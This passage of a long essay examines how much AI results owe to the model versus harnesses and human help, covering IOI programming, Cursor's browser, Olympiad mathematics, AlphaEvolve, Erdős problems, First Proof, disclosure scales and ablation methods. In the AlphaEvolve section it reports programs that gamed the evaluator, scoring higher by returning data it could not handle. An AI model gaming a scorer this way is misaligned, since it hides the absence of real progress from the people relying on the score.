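One reader replied that nobody had claimed a rigorous test. That is a fair defence of Kilpatrick, who included the caveat, and of Joel Z, whose page asks visitors not to treat the project as a benchmark. Still, comparing badge counts encourages people to rank the models, and a caveat about harnesses means little to someone who doesn't know what a harness does. Some press coverage was better, such as The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, which described the support tools and the developer's interventions and judged that the system would have done much worse without the tools.

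Comparing models requires keeping the harness the same. Google compared its own models this way, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that changing the model had a strong effect. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple paths. The model therefore still mattered, unlike in ComtradeBench, where the harness had made it irrelevant. An accurate headline would have been "Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a harness that described the screen in text and kept a map".

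### Picking 50 programs out of thousands

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a hand-designed strategy with a learned one. In 2024, OpenAI's system o1-ioi entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, under the same rules as the human contestants. It had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each.

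The o1-ioi system combined a model that OpenAI had trained further on programming with a strategy designed by its engineers:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on test inputs, which the model also wrote, and group those that gave identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a formula that combined a learned score with penalties for failing tests. The engineers tuned its weights on problems from earlier years.
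5. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, and use the results to rule out others.

OpenAI later ran a version of its newer model, o3, on the same problems. It had no special instructions for subtasks and no grouping or ranking formula.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | How it chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
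| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Those that had used the most computation | 395.64 |

A gold medal needed about 360 points. The model in o1-ioi could evidently write gold-level programs, but the system could not reliably select them. The hand-designed strategy scored 57 points more than random choice, while unlimited checking would have scored 206 more than random choice.

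On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, the harness made a larger difference. Extra training on programming raised the original o1 model's rating from 1673 to 1807, a gain of 134 points. Rejecting programs that failed the public example tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, so the harness added 407 points. An early version of o3 reached 2724.

During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's answers with those of a faster one. This check resembles part of the strategy engineers had written for o1-ioi, which is good evidence that training can replace hand-engineering. The harness may make a decision in one system that the model makes in the next, so a record of which component makes each decision is valid only for a particular version.

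The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, with fresher training data, although it checked that the data did not contain the problems. More importantly, the team still helped o3 by generating 1,024 programs for each problem and using a fixed rule to choose 50. The rule is simple and has nothing to do with programming, so the paper is right to say that o3 does without "IOI-specific, hand-crafted test-time strategies". But it overstates the role of training when it credits the result to "large-scale RL [reinforcement learning] training alone".

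Researchers continued to use hand-designed strategies after o3. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used grouping and ranking to reach gold level at the 2025 olympiad with a model anyone can download. They noted that companies had claimed such results before, "often with undisclosed methods". *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a loop of up to 50 rounds for each subtask. In each round, the model is given the judges' verdicts on earlier submissions and writes 40 programs, for a total of up to 2,000.

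*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) mentions only post-training in its title. Its introduction discloses that the medal-level scores also depended on GenCorrect, a hand-designed procedure that both models use to generate and refine programs over several rounds.

### A browser "from scratch"

In January 2026 Cursor, which sells AI programming software, made a claim about coding agents that one of its engineers soon had to qualify. Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company had set hundreds of agents the goal of "building a web browser from scratch", and that they had produced over a million lines of code in about a week. Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying more specifically that the part that displays pages was "from-scratch"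 and included "a custom JS VM", a program for running the JavaScript in web pages.

The code was public, and people soon checked the file listing its outside libraries. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter nindalf found two libraries from Servo, an existing browser project, and one that connects to an existing JavaScript engine. Nindalf concluded that the browser was just Servo "with extra steps".

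That was an exaggeration too. Another commenter pointed out that the project used Servo's code only for some jobs, such as breaking up HTML and matching style rules, and used a library called Taffy for two kinds of page layout. Lin, replying as wilsonzlin, agreed that the agents could have written some of these parts themselves and said he had begun removing many of the libraries. But he denied that the agents had only glued libraries together, and listed several large components they were developing.

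Lin said in an interview with the programmer Simon Willison that the agents had chosen almost all the libraries, and that he had never told them which parts to write themselves (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). One agent apparently added the existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap while others worked on a new one. The new engine wasn't working yet, and another agent had switched JavaScript off. The agents decided to use Taffy, so the ownership condition holds for that decision. But "from scratch" is a claim about who wrote the code, so it doesn't hold for Taffy, which people wrote.

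The claim of autonomy was more accurate, though the press stretched it. The headline of *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) said the agents had worked "with no human help". Lin told Willison that once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Before the runs, however, Lin had designed a harness with separate agents for planning, working and judging progress. The project also gave the agents the official web standards, taught them to compare screenshots with a reference image, and divided the browser into separate streams of work. Lin disclosed the planners, workers and judge in his original post, where he wrote that "the harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more".

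Some also doubted that the browser worked. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 errors when trying to build it and found no working version among the last 100 changes. Lin then published a newer version that fixed the build and showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN.

The same critic later built a browser, also in the programming language Rust, by steering a single agent for three days. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. The two browsers differ too much in scope to compare fairly, but the second suggests that a person's guidance can contribute a lot.

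Cursor could have avoided most of the argument by writing, "Our agents ran for a week without intervention and wrote much of an experimental browser. They used existing libraries for parts of its parsing and layout, and we designed their harness and instructions."

### When the whole system's score is the right one

Companies can reply that nobody uses a language model without a harness, and that customers, who buy the complete system, should care about what it achieves rather than which part produced the result. Zhang and colleagues accept a version of this argument when they allow developers to just relabel a score.

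The argument is sound if the announcement names the system, customers get the same harness, and their work resembles the test. ComtradeBench's original harness removes duplicates reliably, and a firm that wants clean trade records would gain nothing by giving that job to a model that might fail. The price must also be for the system that earned the score, because a score based on 10,000 attempts is of little use to a customer who can afford only one.

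The cases above mostly fail these tests. OpenAI built o1-ioi's selection strategy for programming contests. Joel Z's harness was a personal project for a single game, and its prompt for solving boulder puzzles would not help with office work. Lin wrote that the techniques behind the browser would "eventually inform" Cursor's product, so customers could not yet buy what had produced the result. Each system's score was a real achievement, but buyers could not tell from it what they would get.

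The argument also can't justify comparing models that ran in different harnesses, because a customer may be able to combine the better model with the better harness. Even a buyer who cares only about the complete system may need to know which part produces the result. On the duplicate-records task, all seven models submitted perfect records with the original harness. A buyer who knew why would choose the cheapest model or ask whether the task needed a model at all.

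## Expert help in AI mathematics and science

Engineers write most of a harness before a run begins, and anyone who has the code can read it. In mathematics, specialists can also help during or after the work, and their help may leave no record. If a mathematician tells a model to go back to its second idea, that advice can determine whether the model finds a proof, but outsiders will learn of it only if someone reports it.

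### Where people contribute to a discovery

People can contribute at eight points:

1. They choose the problem. Someone who knows the field can pick questions that suit the system.
2. They state it formally. Some systems read problems only in a special logical language, and the translator settles what counts as an answer.
3. They give hints, either about this problem or about problems of its kind.
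4. They build the evaluator, a program that scores candidate answers.
5. They steer between attempts, for example by saying which failed approach deserves another try.
6. They pick which outputs to keep.
7. They repair gaps and errors.
8. They write up the result, which includes finding out who else has worked on it.

An announcement that an AI proved a theorem credits the AI with the argument. That credit is inaccurate if a person gave the AI a hint containing the main idea or supplied a difficult missing step. Choosing the problem for the AI usually doesn't make the credit inaccurate, because readers assume that a person asked the question. But if a team tries hundreds of problems and announces the few that worked, readers need to know how many it tried. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) lists the number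 of attempts and the amount of human support among the facts that public evidence about AI mathematics often leaves out.

### Translations and hints at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That score is equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of such systems, that experts first translated the problems into the formal languages the two systems use.

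Experts translated the problems, but the systems still worked out the proofs. Translation takes judgement, though, because Lean can accept a formal statement that means something different from the original. Human contestants also have to interpret the questions themselves. An accurate headline would have been "AI systems solved four of six Olympiad problems after experts translated them".

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI used models that worked in ordinary language on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Each model scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). The Olympiad certified Google's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. Willison noted that neither model used tools or the internet.

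Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed different things about the help their models had received. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had trained its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, on additional problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It had also given the model "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and added "general hints and tips" on Olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI described its test conditions, which The Decoder reported as two 4.5-hour sessions without outside help. Critics complained that OpenAI had not explained the model's architecture, training data or costs. Without knowing the training data, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's model had learned from a similar collection of solutions.

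Google's hints may have made no difference. In an update to its story, The Decoder reported that, according to DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh, a Deep Think system could reach the same score without the Olympiad material or the special instructions. If so, the result reflects the model's own ability, and the help Google disclosed was unnecessary.

Human design can matter much more for a weaker model. The Decoder reported that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5% on the Olympiad's problems. But *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an experiment in which two other researchers used a hand-built harness to bring the same model to gold-medal level. The harness had the model write solutions and then check them.

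### What experts add to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical constructions by having language models repeatedly rewrite a computer program. A user supplies a problem description that becomes part of the prompt, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that scores every new version and that AlphaEvolve cannot change.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. They had earlier watched specialists inside Google use the system and found that how an expert framed a problem affected how well AlphaEvolve did. One example was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve did worse when specialists asked it directly for the best arrangement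 than when they asked for a search with a time limit, which improved both the starting points and the search method. The specialists spent many months finding out which framings worked.

The team then wrote this advice into the prompt of an assistant that helps new users set up their experiments. A mathematician can now type a one-line question and benefit from months of expert advice without knowing it. If asked whether they gave any hints, that mathematician would truthfully say no, so a reviewer should also ask to see the assistant's standing instructions.

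Experts also had to guard against programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator. Some of AlphaEvolve's programs made no mathematical progress but scored higher because they returned a type of data the evaluator wasn't designed to handle. Users had to notice this and rewrite their definition of success.

Expert help would weaken a claim that AlphaEvolve solved the problem unaided. It doesn't weaken a claim that AlphaEvolve found a particular construction, because the search did produce the construction and anyone can check it. Bäuerle and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a scientific instrument that experts steer and calibrate.

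### Erdős problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public website tracks. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". The solutions were already in the literature, and Weil's post has since been deleted.

The human help in this case came from the mathematicians who had already solved the problems. GPT-5 located their work, which is useful when a website wrongly lists a problem as open, but saying it "found solutions" to "unsolved" problems implies that it solved them itself. Olson (2025), in the newspaper column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused the model of passing off answers from the internet as its own. But the claim that misled the public was in Weil's post. He could have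 written that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open.

Two months later Feng and colleagues tested how often an AI system really solves such problems. They ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. Aletheia uses one component to write a solution, another to check it and a third to revise it. Mathematicians then went through its answers:

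| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

Two of the four new results solved only part of a problem. Of the other nine correct answers, five pointed to a published solution and four rediscovered one. One of those four answered a problem nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

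Feng and colleagues searched the records of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied the four rediscovered solutions. They concede that this can't rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces material from its training data without identifying the source. The mathematicians also corrected minor inaccuracies in some answers. Someone who heard only about the four new results would greatly overestimate the system, since it attempted 700 problems and 137 of the 200 graded answers were fundamentally flawed.

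### Two accounts of human supervision at First Proof

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. They had solved the problems but not published the proofs, and they gave everyone about a week to attempt them. Under their rules, an AI "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of a problem.

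OpenAI and Google DeepMind both took part in First Proof and described what their staff had done. OpenAI's account is *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and Google DeepMind's is *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

| | OpenAI's internal model | Google's Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising | Staff copied the problems word for word |
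| Expert comments during the work | Staff asked for some proofs to be expanded or clarified after experts commented | None |
| Checking and formatting | Staff set up an exchange between the model and ChatGPT | Staff used one prompt, written in advance |
| Choosing between attempts | For some problems, people picked the best of a few | People picked a preferred answer from two runs |
| Published record | All ten attempts, with examples that "aim to simulate" the staff's prompts | Raw prompts and outputs |
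| Problems solved | At least five, in OpenAI's view | Six, by majority opinion of experts, one of them disputed |

OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and admitted that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. Even if its staff added no mathematical ideas of their own, recognising which failed strategy deserves another try is part of a mathematician's skill and comes close to the help that the rules forbid. OpenAI did not say which problems its staff had helped with in this way, so readers can't subtract them from the total.

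The requests for clarification are easier to defend. Google's team argued that a proof could still count as autonomous after such a request if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the person contributed no mathematics. OpenAI published simulated examples instead of transcripts, so observers could not judge this.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had admitted its solutions came from "undisclosed human guidance". This is too harsh for the March version of their paper, because by then OpenAI had described the kinds of guidance it gave, though not the details. Feng and colleagues were also writing about a competitor.

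Google's own score includes some human judgement. The team ran Aletheia with two underlying models. By the experts' majority verdicts, one run solved four problems and the other five. The team then picked the better answer to each problem, which brought the total to six. It had noted that using experts to select among attempts could bring "a potentially huge performance advantage", and it admitted that its own choices drew on its expertise. The word "Autonomously" in the title accurately describes how Aletheia produced the proofs, but not entirely how it reached a score of six. The report gives the results of both runs, so readers can see the scores without this selection.

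The organisers had trouble judging the entries. "How do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" asked Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, in Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. So they ran the second round themselves. Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that for a model that is not public, "we need to run it", because otherwise nobody would know what the test was measuring.

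*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a round of testing on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. Each system received ten new problems and had to answer without further interaction. The organisers later released the logs, costs, referee reports and harness code, according to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026). Tao reports that at least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems.

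With this design, nobody has to trust a company's account of what its staff did. But it also meant the round could not show what the strongest systems could do, because, as the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported, the organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal AI.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Most results will never go through such a test, so readers still need a good way to record who did what. After consulting mathematicians, Feng and colleagues proposed rating each result on two scales. One is for autonomy:

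| Level | Who supplied the core mathematics | Example from Google's own work |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People, with minor or routine help from AI | Aletheia improved one bound in a paper on algorithms |
| C, collaboration | Both, in essential ways | Aletheia outlined a proof about networks, and two mathematicians worked it out |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI, with no essential human intervention | Aletheia calculated "eigenweights", constants that arise in a branch of geometry |

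The other scale rates mathematical importance from 0 (suitable as a student exercise) through 2 (a publishable paper) to 4 (a once-in-a-generation breakthrough). A result rated A2 is therefore publishable mathematics that an AI produced essentially alone. The separate scales prevent the common mistake of taking a highly autonomous result to be an important one. Feng and colleagues rated the four new Erdős results as highly autonomous but no higher than 1 for importance.

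They also proposed a human-AI interaction card, which lists in order what each side contributed and links to the original prompts and outputs. One of their cards covers a paper that began with Erdős problem 1051, a question about infinite series. Its contents, slightly reworded, are:

| Step | Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Asked the problem as Erdős and Graham stated it in 1980 |
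| 2 | Aletheia | Gave a correct solution |
| 3 | Human | Stated and proved a more general version, and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Proposed a still more general version, with arguments that were not rigorous |
| 5 | Human | Extended the theorem further, completed a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the results could not be improved |

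The team rated this paper C2. The card shows why "AI solves Erdős problem" would be a fair description of the second step but a misleading one of the finished paper. It works like an ownership map, listing who did each step in chronological order, which suits a project where people and models take turns.

The levels are hard to apply. Level H covers contributions that the human authors "could have supplied". Feng and colleagues rate the paper on algorithms Level H, but they also report that Aletheia's bound was better than any the mathematicians or other AI systems had found. It is a guess whether the authors could have matched it with more time. A rating that depends on such guesses gives authors room to choose the level that suits them.

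In their abstract, Feng and colleagues say that the eigenweights paper involved "no human intervention". Later they explain that people wrote the final versions of all their papers, because they believe only people can take responsibility for a paper's contents. People also posed the question and then asked Aletheia to extend its answer to two more families of cases. All the mathematics came from Aletheia, so level A is reasonable, but they should have written "no human contribution to the mathematics" in the abstract.

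Cards also leave out failures. The eigenweights card doesn't show that the result came from a wider set of tests on research problems, and that the AI made no progress by itself on most of them. A line stating how many problems were attempted and why this one was chosen would fix the omission.

Some later announcements used credit lines too short to show how much a person had contributed. Liu reports that in August 2026 L. Alpöge of Anthropic posted a construction that an internal version of Claude had produced "under his direction", and that in November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found "working with Claude". The hypothesis is a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof would rank at level 4 for importance. But "working with" could describe anything from a person supplying the strategy to a person typing the question,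 and neither phrase gives enough detail to choose between levels C and A. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors, and gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, which many announcements omit.

### Disclosing help stage by stage

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, think a single label for a whole paper hides too much. They classify each stage of the work separately:

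| Stage | Possible ratings |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | F-0: a person posed it; F-1: AI refined it; F-2: AI originated it |
| Finding the solution | S-0: direct prompting; S-1: a long exchange with people; S-2: an automated harness |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0: nobody checked all of it; A-1: the authors did; A-2: an independent expert did; A-3: a proof assistant such as Lean did |
| Checking the computations | N-0: the proof needs none; N-1: ordinary numerical evidence; N-2: a rigorous certificate; N-3: an independently repeated or formally verified certificate |
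| Writing the explanation | T-0: mainly AI; T-1: AI text revised by the authors; T-2: mainly people |

The letter A here stands for the analysis in a proof, so a proof rated A-3 may be entirely a person's work. Feng and colleagues use the letter for autonomy.

Tian rated one of his own papers, on storing data across several computers, F-0, S-1, A-1, N-2 and T-1. He chose the problem and guided the investigation, in which GPT-6 Astra suggested a key argument. Further prompting produced a first draft and exact certificates for the calculations. Tian then checked the reasoning and revised the text. The five ratings fit on one line and give a reader much more information than the label "AI-assisted".

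A proof often reduces a theorem to a long calculation, and a program can certify the calculation while an error remains in the reduction. The reasoning and the computations therefore need separate ratings. Tian and Narayanan give the example of a result on how much information a channel can carry when it loses some of the bits. The computations had rigorous certificates, but the result's author said that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan inferred a rating of A-0 and called the overall claim provisional.

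They applied the scales to 24 recent results in information theory, the mathematics of communication. People had formulated the problem in all 24. In 11 cases the public descriptions did not reveal how people had used the AI to find the solution, and in nine they did not establish who, if anyone, had checked the reasoning. The sample is small and was chosen as an illustration, and AI helped to find and classify the papers. Even so, it is striking that nearly half the cases lacked such basic information even though most of them acknowledged using AI.

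Tian and Narayanan advise against giving percentages for human and machine contributions. Time spent, length of text and originality would each give a different figure, and a one-page lemma may have made the whole theorem possible. They recommend describing the important pieces separately. For a paper that contained a theorem and computer experiments, they used two entries, because the AI had proved the theorem under the authors' general direction, while people had directed the experiments much more closely.

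Like the cards, these scales don't cover failed attempts or how people chose the published output. A complete disclosure would have to add both. Jiang and colleagues go further and propose evaluating a specific version of the whole workflow, which includes the exact problem statement, the model and tools, the computing resources, every human intervention and the history of reviews.

A simpler proposal comes from the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Tao quotes its advice that every paper should have a section headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure". He follows the advice in his own essay with one sentence, saying that he used AI to search the literature, draw diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into an article. That is enough for an essay whose ideas are his own. For a theorem, readers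 could not tell from a list of tools whether a model had corrected the spelling or found the proof.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva give a fuller account for five results in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. People chose all five problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro searched for the proofs without mathematical hints. Four of its proofs were essentially correct and mostly needed better writing, although they contained a few wrong citations and small errors. The fifth had the right structure but was incomplete, so the authors reorganised it and filled in steps that the model had only indicated. They also put the original outputs online so other mathematicians can judge how much the repairs contributed.

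### The penalty for honest disclosure

Acuaviva and Acuaviva also raise a serious objection to all such proposals. If mathematicians think less of a theorem because AI helped to prove it, and nobody can detect help that authors conceal, honest authors will lose credit to dishonest ones. Young researchers would suffer most, because their careers may depend on a few results. Some might also keep their best ideas away from AI for fear of losing credit, which would slow mathematics down.

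Companies face the opposite problem, since human help makes their results look less impressive. Google mentioned the hints and collection of solutions it used at the 2025 Olympiad, and a reader could easily conclude that its model had needed more help than OpenAI's. But the reader would know only that Google had disclosed more. Feng and colleagues observe that some mathematicians also have an incentive to overstate what AI did in their work, because it brings publicity.

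Acuaviva and Acuaviva reply that the community should judge a theorem by its correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, however its authors found it, but should still require them to be open about the process. This standard would remove much of the penalty for mathematicians if hiring committees adopted it. It can't help a company announcing a new AI capability, because the company is making a claim about where the proof came from.

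Companies can also rerun the test without the help they disclosed. If the score stays the same, as Ramasesh said it did for Google, the disclosure does them no harm. Letting outsiders run the system, as in the second round of First Proof, removes the advantage of keeping quiet. Keeping quiet is also risky, because it invites suspicion that can harm a company even if its model did work alone. Critics faulted OpenAI for saying too little about its Olympiad model, and Scientific American raised the possibility that some answers in the first round of First Proof relied on undisclosed human input.

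Individual mathematicians have no comparable test. Tao describes covert use of AI as the outcome to avoid "at all costs", and suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it with proper credit to earlier work. This rule would keep out proofs that nobody understands, but a mathematician who had studied a model's proof for long enough could give the talk without mentioning the model.

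## Measuring how much each component contributes

Readers who know that a component was used, such as Google's hints for the 2025 Olympiad, still don't know how much it mattered. To find that out, someone has to change the component and run the system again.

### Three experiments

 *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well language models plan ablations, asks for experiments that attribute a method's performance to its major parts, and lets the planner remove, replace or add a part. For a claim about learning, three experiments are the most useful:

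| Experiment | What it estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component and keep the rest | The loss when everything else is in place | Whether another component covers for the missing one |
| Replace it with a simple or random version | What its skill adds beyond having something in its place | Whether a better simple version would do as well |
| Run the hand-engineered parts with no learning | How much of the score needs no training | Whether people could have engineered the rest too |

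One way to measure a component's contribution is to remove it, as OpenAI did with the shaped reward in a small Dota 2 run. Another is to replace it with something uninformative, as the San Diego group did when it substituted meaningless coordinates for a chip's rough layout. A third is to run the hand-engineered part alone. A script with no model, for example, nearly matched the leaders on ComtradeBench.

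Removing a component can break whatever depends on it, which makes the component seem more important than it is. Replacing the component instead keeps the system running. For example, an engineer could replace the can-collecting robot's learned choice between searching and waiting with a coin toss. If the robot still collected about as many cans, learning to make that choice well would have contributed little.

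### When components overlap

Removing components one at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that a delivery robot finds its way with a learned vision network and a hand-written map. These invented figures show how many of 100 parcels it delivers:

| | No map | Map |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 20 | 76 |
| Network | 80 | 84 |

The network and the map together raise deliveries by 64. Removing only the network from the full system loses 8 deliveries, and removing only the map loses 4, because either component can largely make up for the absence of the other. Someone who ran only these two tests would conclude that neither matters much.

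Components can also depend on each other. If the robot delivered 30 parcels with either component alone and 84 with both, removing either one would reduce deliveries by 54. The two losses would add up to 108, more than the total gain of 64 from having both.

A full factorial design avoids both mistakes by testing every combination, as in the table. The interaction is the score with both components, minus the two scores with only one, plus the score with neither. It is $84-80-76+20=-52$ for the overlapping components and $84-30-30+20=44$ for the dependent ones. An interaction of zero would mean that each component adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

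Anyone who wants a single share for each component can average over the orders of adding them. In the first example, the network adds 60 deliveries if it comes first and 8 if it comes after the map, an average of 34. The map adds 56 or 4, an average of 30. The shares now add up to 64. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. For $n$ components it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

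where $S$ is the set of components added before $i$ in a given order, and $f$ is the score. Adding components in every order and removing them in every order give the same averages.

A share of 34 is still a poor guide for a customer who already has the map, because the network adds 8 for that customer. With two or three components, publishing the whole table is better.

Each added component doubles the number of combinations to test. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model harness: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism. On questions that require several facts, tools accounted for about 70% of the combined size of the five Shapley values, and planning had a negative value. Over ten runs, a small Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components.

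*llmSHAP* (2025) warns that Shapley values can lose some of their mathematical guarantees when a language model's output varies from one call to the next. Researchers should therefore run each combination of components several times and use the same average score for it in every comparison.

### The details behind PPO

PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and OpenAI trained both OpenAI Five and the robot hand with it. Like the older method TRPO, it is designed to keep any single update from changing the policy too much. TRPO explicitly limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, while PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio. Many researchers credited clipping with PPO's better results.

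Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other differences in the standard code, which the PPO paper had described briefly or not at all. The code rescaled rewards, for example, and started the networks from specially chosen weights. The team then tested each update method with and without such details on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, training at least 80 agents for each average reward:

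| Task | TRPO | TRPO with the details | PPO without the details | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Averaged over both orders, the details contribute 408, 397 and 288 points on the three tasks, and PPO's update method contributes 93, 73 and −68. Most of PPO's advantage came from the details. On Humanoid, they add 444 points to TRPO but only 132 to PPO, so an experimenter who had only removed them from PPO would have greatly underestimated how much they can contribute.

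The comparison was slightly uneven because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of implementation details for TRPO and added one that PPO cannot use, but kept PPO's standard set. This may explain some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid. They also trained PPO without clipping, again searching for the best details, and concluded that clipping was unnecessary for high performance. That version did slightly better than standard PPO on Humanoid but scored 425 points lower on Walker2d, so the conclusion is too broad.

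People designed both the clipping and the details, so the mistake here was not crediting learning for hand-engineered work. But any announcement that attributes a system's success to one component could similarly credit the wrong one.

### AlphaGeometry with and without its language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system that took part in the 2024 Olympiad, combines a learned language model with a hand-engineered deduction engine. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how they divide the work:

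1. People translate the problem into a specialised geometric language.
2. The engine applies fixed rules and algebra until it proves the result or runs out of new facts.
3. If the engine fails, the language model suggests an extra point or other construction.
4. The engine tries again with the addition, and the loop continues until it finds a proof or reaches a limit.

For instance, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. The engine then does all the deduction. The paper's abstract discloses that the language model guides "a symbolic deduction engine".

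AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, which Trinh and colleagues compare in their abstract with ten for the previous best method. Without the language model, its deduction engine solved 14, partly because the team had added algebraic reasoning to an older engine that solved seven. With construction rules written by people, the engine solved 18. The language model therefore helped the system solve 11 more problems than the engine alone and seven more than the engine with hand-written rules. The paper includes all these figures, so readers can separate the language model's contribution from the engine's.

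Wu's method, the previous best, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and solved 15 of the 30 problems, though they could translate only 26 for their software. Running it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without a language model, solved 21, and running it alongside all of AlphaGeometry solved 27.

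These results form another factorial table. The language model adds 11 solved problems to the engine alone and six when Wu's method is also available, for an average of 8.5. Wu's method adds seven without the language model and two with it, for an average of 4.5. The language model still contributes more, but the result depends on it less than the original comparison suggested.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with random constructions and solved 25 problems. They solved 28 with hand-written rules that favoured promising points, such as places where three lines meet. They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which reduces its score to 24.

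This is strong evidence that these problems do not require a learned model, but weaker evidence about what the model contributed to AlphaGeometry, because Duan and colleagues also used a different engine. Theirs ran about 20 times faster and, unlike the original, could reason about two names for the same point. A cleaner test would use random constructions with the original engine and the same computing budget.

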